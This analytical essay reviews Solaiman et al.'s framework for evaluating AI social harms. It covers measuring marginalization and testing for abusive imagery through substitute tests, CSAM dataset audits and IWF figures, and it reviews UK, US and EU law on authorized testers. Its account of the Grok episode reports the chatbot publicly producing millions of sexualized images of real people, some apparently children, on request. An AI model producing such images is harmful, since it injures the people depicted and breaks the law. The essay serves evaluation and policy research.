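The main weakness of this part of the framework is that it never defines marginalization in a measurable way. Solaiman et al. write that evaluating it "will depend on context", but do not say how long an evaluator should wait or how large a change should count. Two evaluators could study the same hospital chatbot and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. A developer could also choose the definition that makes its system look best.

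Two citations in the 2024 revision are less helpful than a reader might expect. Solaiman et al. advise evaluators to account for marginalized people's unseen or uncredited work, and cite reference 377. That paper is about undeclared work in Bosnia and Herzegovina, which is a different subject from credit for contributions to AI. On long-term effects, they cite reference 133, a survey of intersectional fairness, which concerns people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. For research on long-term effects, a reader would probably do better with the 2025 survey of long-term fairness by Gohar and others, which Valdrighi and colleagues recommend.

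Solaiman et al. partly answer the complaint about definitions in their section on bias, where they argue that evaluation "cannot be fully standardized and static" because contexts differ and the meaning of social categories changes. They do not repeat this argument for marginalization, but it applies there at least as well. A threshold that suits a loan service would make little sense for an eating disorder helpline. However, the 2024 revision calls for policy bodies to standardize appropriate evaluations for each category and coordinate them internationally. The two positions are compatible if the standard sets out which decisions evaluators must make and publish, and lets them make those decisions to suit each setting.

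The missing parts are not especially hard to supply for a single deployment. Suppose a hospital network plans to introduce a chatbot that helps patients book care. Before launch, the evaluator and patients could define marginalization as a widening gap between two language groups in the share of patients seen within two weeks. They could agree to measure the gap after a year and to treat a widening of five percentage points or more as a harm. If the network introduces the chatbot in only half its clinics at first, the other half provides a comparison. The results below are invented.

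| Patients seen within two weeks | Clinics with the chatbot | Clinics without it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% to 66% | 70% to 71% | −5 points |
| Group B | 80% to 84% | 80% to 81% | +3 points |

The estimated effect is the change in the gap at clinics with the chatbot minus the change at clinics without it. The chatbot seems to have widened the gap by eight points, which exceeds the threshold. The estimate assumes that the two sets of clinics would otherwise have changed in the same way, so the network should preferably choose at random which clinics get the chatbot first. The estimate also needs a margin of error, as in the earlier tests. The evaluator should state in the report that a year is short for measuring harm that may build up over decades.

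The choice of outcome matters more than the arithmetic, and it depends on whose expertise counts. Engineers might choose accuracy, managers waiting times, and patients whether anyone believed them. Solaiman et al. refer to the "epistemic privilege" of those most affected, meaning that people who live with a harm know things about it that outsiders don't. They suggest red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures, and locally led, paid focus groups that work with engineers to think through possible harms. They do not say who decides if the focus group and the engineers disagree. Patients may be better judges of which outcomes matter, and statisticians of whether the data show a change, but a developer who pays both groups still has considerable influence over what gets published.

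The 2023 preprint draws on the work of the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha to address part of this problem. Smuha proposes mandatory impact assessments with opportunities for public feedback, and independent collection of information about AI's effects on society. She also argues for rights to information, to justice and to participation in public decisions about AI, even for people who cannot show that a system harmed them individually. That last condition matters for marginalization. In the hospital example, a patient in group A who waited three weeks could not prove that the chatbot was the cause, since nearly a third of the group waited more than two weeks before the hospital began using it.

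## Assessing abusive and violent content

Someone who finds a fake nude picture of themselves online has little doubt that it is harmful. But an evaluator cannot simply test a system by asking it to make one, because making it may be cruel, illegal or both. Abusive content is therefore the hardest part of the category to test directly.

In Solaiman et al.'s framework, abusive and violent content includes threats of violence, harassment, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual images of a real person, including synthetic ones, made or shared without that person's consent. CSAM includes material made with AI. Solaiman et al. add that the harm falls unevenly by gender, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation, religion and other social categories.

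The framework's evidence on women and girls is weaker than it should be. The 2024 revision cites a 2017 news item from the European Institute for Gender Equality, which predates modern image generators, and a 2023 report by Home Security Heroes, a commercial site. The *New York Times* analysis of the chatbot Grok, discussed below, is a stronger source because the reporters examined a large set of images and explained their method, but it covers only one system.

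Solaiman et al. do not name a repeatable test for this kind of content. They ask evaluators to settle consent with the person affected and to take care around trauma, because the effects of childhood abuse can resurface throughout a person's life. They also warn that training an evaluation model on CSAM, or keeping CSAM for reference, is often illegal. This advice is sensible, but it mostly tells evaluators what to avoid. To plan their work, evaluators need to separate three questions.

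| Question | Lawful evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system produce such content? | Authorized testers, or tests with harmless substitutes | Passing a substitute test does not prove that the system is safe |
| Does its training data contain such content? | Dataset audits | Audits need access to the data and mostly find images already known to be illegal |
| How often are people harmed? | Hotline reports and victim surveys | Many victims never report, and some never find out |

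### Testing what a system can produce

Threats and harassment in text are the easiest to test. In most countries, an evaluator can lawfully ask a chatbot to threaten an invented person, vary that person's gender, race or religion, and compare how often the chatbot complies. Solaiman et al. point to existing measures of toxicity, hurtfulness and offensiveness for scoring the replies. Human reviewers should check a sample because text filters make mistakes.

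Intimate images of adults require consent, and an evaluator can use harmless substitutes to test whether a system checks for it. Adult volunteers could supply photographs of themselves and agree to specific, non-sexual edits, such as replacing a coat with a football shirt. The test can show that a system changes people's clothes without checking who they are or whether they agreed, and the evaluator doesn't have to make an intimate image. The volunteers' consent should cover who sees the results and how long the evaluator keeps them, and volunteers should be able to withdraw.

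Consent is harder to establish for images already in circulation, because an evaluator can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. Someone who published a holiday photograph did not agree to let others alter it. Contacting the people pictured can also do harm, since some will learn for the first time that a sexual image of them exists. It is probably better to work through a victim support organization and let people come forward.

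Using volunteers does not make a test for child sexual abuse material acceptable, and an evaluator without legal authorization should not try to produce such material, even to show that a filter works. After taking legal advice, the evaluator may be able to test, with image generation switched off, whether the system refuses requests for it. They can also ask the developer how many requests it blocked and what it reported to the authorities. These checks show whether a safeguard responds, but not what the model could produce if it failed.

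A result of zero failures also needs a margin of error. If a system produces no prohibited content in *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). After 300 such tests, that limit is 1%, which would mean 10,000 prohibited images in a million similar requests. Real requests may also differ from the evaluator's, so the actual failure rate could be even higher.

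### Auditing the training data

Researchers can audit a dataset for abusive content without generating any. For *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million images and captions from the web. They found images of rape, pornography and racist stereotypes, and many harmless search terms relating to women returned sexual pictures. A model trained on the collection may learn to link ordinary words for women with pornography.

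Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched for CSAM in LAION-5B, a much larger successor that developers had used to train popular image generators. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material and used classifiers to find further candidates. Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organizations confirmed more than 1,000 of them. LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, took it offline and in 2024 released a version with 2,236 suspect links removed.

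The count was almost certainly too low, because fingerprints match only images that investigators have already catalogued, and many links in the dataset no longer worked. Even so, it confirmed that the dataset contained CSAM. An evaluator repeating the exercise should involve a body such as the Canadian Centre for Child Protection from the start and let its staff verify matches, so that nobody else has to view or store the images. Solaiman et al. recommend flagging datasets that contain abusive material and neither distributing nor training on them.

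Replacing a dataset does not change models already trained on it. Outsiders usually can't audit a closed model's data, so the evaluator may only be able to report whether the developer describes such an audit and who carried it out. A clean audit would also not prove that a model cannot produce illegal images.

### Estimating how often people are harmed

The best-known counts of AI-generated CSAM come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed. Its figures for 2025 show why the unit of counting matters.

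| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Reports containing AI material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |

The first row comes from the IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), with the 2024 figure calculated from the percentage. The second comes from *The Independent*'s *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and the third from the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). All three changes are correct, but the last is so large mainly because the IWF had found only 13 videos the year before. If the counts use the same definitions, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. The shift to video is more worrying, especially since the UK Government reports that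 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe legal category.

None of these figures measures prevalence, which is how much material exists or how many people it harms. Suppose there were 10,000 illegal images online in each of two years, and analysts found 2% of them in the first year and 5% in the second. The count would rise by 150%, from 200 to 500, even though the number of images online had stayed the same. Counts can also rise because more people know about a hotline, or because one offender adds hundreds of images of the same child. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* states that its figures don't necessarily represent unique individuals.

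The same caution applies to Report Remove, a service that the IWF and the helpline Childline run for children in the UK who want sexual images of themselves taken down. Since 2025, children have been able to say they believe an image is fake. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* gives 397 such reports for all of 2025 and 420 for the first half of 2026, so the monthly rate roughly doubled. Some of that growth may come from children learning about the new option. The figures also include older kinds of image editing and images that did not meet the legal threshold for CSAM. Still, every report came from a child who thought someone had faked a sexual image of them, which is serious whatever the trend.

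The next jump in reports may partly reflect regulation. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, finalized rules in November 2026 that will require large platforms to search for previously unseen CSAM in publicly shared content. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, says the rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves. An evaluator comparing reports from 2026 and 2027 should check how much more platforms searched.

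Surveys avoid some of these problems because they also reach victims who never filed a report. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, including Australia, Mexico, South Korea and the US. Of the respondents, 2.2% said they had been victims of synthetic intimate imagery, and 1.8% said they had made, shared or threatened to share it. With a sample that large, the sampling error for the first figure is only about 0.2 percentage points either way.

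Other errors could be much larger. The estimate could be too low because people can't report images they have never seen, or too high because some people answer carelessly. If 1% of non-victims ticked the wrong box, they would account for nearly half of the 2.2%. The survey also predates the events of early 2026, so it is better as a baseline than as a current estimate. An evaluator repeating its questions would learn more from a sample of the general public than from a system's users, because most victims may not be users.

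### The Grok episode

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress or sexualize people in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Requests surged on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

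The *New York Times* team of Conger and colleagues estimated how many of the images were sexualized, as did the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). The CCDH is a nonprofit that Musk had unsuccessfully sued in 2023 over its earlier research on X, with an appeal still pending.

| | *The New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
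| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Images of women that an AI model judged sexual | Men, women or children in sexual positions or revealing clothing, including swimwear |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The totals probably differ mainly because CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and because the reporters aimed for a conservative figure. An evaluator therefore should not divide one total by the other to find the share of victims who were women. Chance explains very little of the gap. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH's sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, which gives a margin of error of less than one percentage point.

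The figure for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children and scaled this up to an estimate of more than 23,000. Because the estimate rests on so few images, its 95% interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age. Neither group could establish consent by looking at the pictures, so their totals are not exact counts of non-consensual intimate imagery. Some adults may have edited their own photographs, but others plainly had not agreed, including a woman who replied to an altered image of herself, "I didn't give you my permission".

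On 8 January, X restricted image creation on Grok's account to some paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. The following week, X said that the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing and that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

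Removal was also incomplete. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and anyone with the direct address could still open images from some deleted posts. An evaluator checking a company's response should therefore test every place where people can use the system, and later check whether the images are still accessible.

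Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the US opened investigations, and SpaceDaily carried a news agency report that several countries had banned Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that the tool was still operating in the US with limited government intervention.

Outsiders could measure the episode only because Grok had posted the images publicly. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch into such images across the network. Nobody outside the company could make a similar estimate for the private app. But much of the risk was foreseeable without illegal tests. A trial with adult volunteers' photographs and harmless changes of clothing would have shown that Grok altered pictures of real people on request and published the results.

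### What has changed in the law

The 2024 revision calls for updated laws on generated content that causes real harm even though it may not accurately portray a real person. It says little about what testers should be allowed to do. Britain has since passed laws on both such content and what testers may do, while the main changes in the US and the EU concern the images and the tools that make them.

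The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to create child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It also provides for a testing defence, under which the government can authorize named people or organizations to check what AI systems can produce. The defence originally covered only CSAM, but before the act passed, the government widened it to include extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate imagery.

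The act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In August, the official text still showed the offence concerning image generators as not in force. The testing defence protects a tester only after ministers make regulations, Parliament approves them, and the government authorizes that tester. Anyone who claims to have tested a model for CSAM under this law should be able to name the regulations and produce the authorization.

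The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate imagery, including realistic AI forgeries. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. An evaluator can test a platform's response by asking how many valid requests it received and what share it met on time. The act has no exemption for people who test AI models.

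A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize sharing manipulated sexual images without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. In 2026, during negotiations on amending the AI Act, EU lawmakers backed a ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Evaluators should check the ban's final wording and start date before citing it, because a rule aimed at specialized apps may not cover a general chatbot such as Grok. EU rules on CSAM are being negotiated separately. In *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* (2026), the IWF called on the EU to criminalize all forms of AI-generated CSAM.

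### How widely to allow testing

The case for wider testing is that developers can't fix a safeguard without knowing when it fails. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* accepts this, saying that companies are legally blocked from testing for illegal images or face significant legal risk if they do. Ministers likewise told the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers who created illegal images could face prosecution (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). A ban on testing may therefore leave a careful company knowing less about its own model than the people who misuse it do.

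The argument for keeping testing narrow is that tests can produce the material the law is meant to suppress. Staff may have to view this material, it may depict a real child, and a poorly secured collection could leak. A broad exemption could also give offenders an excuse. The UK Government plans for some of these risks by letting ministers attach conditions, withdraw authorizations and create fines for testers who break the rules.

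The narrow approach seems right for CSAM. Researchers can answer some of the questions with dataset audits and refusal tests, without creating new material, and a few specialist teams can probably handle most of the rest. The argument for this approach is weaker for images of adults, because volunteers can consent to substitute tests and many more researchers could take part safely.

Narrow authorization may make it harder for a critic of the government or of a large developer to get approval, because ministers choose the testers and set their conditions without a vote in Parliament on each one. Small developers may also wait longer for a test than large ones. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to go further. A reasonable compromise would be to authorize several independent organizations, require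 them to test models before release and after major updates, and publish the number of tests and failures for each model without describing the methods or the material.
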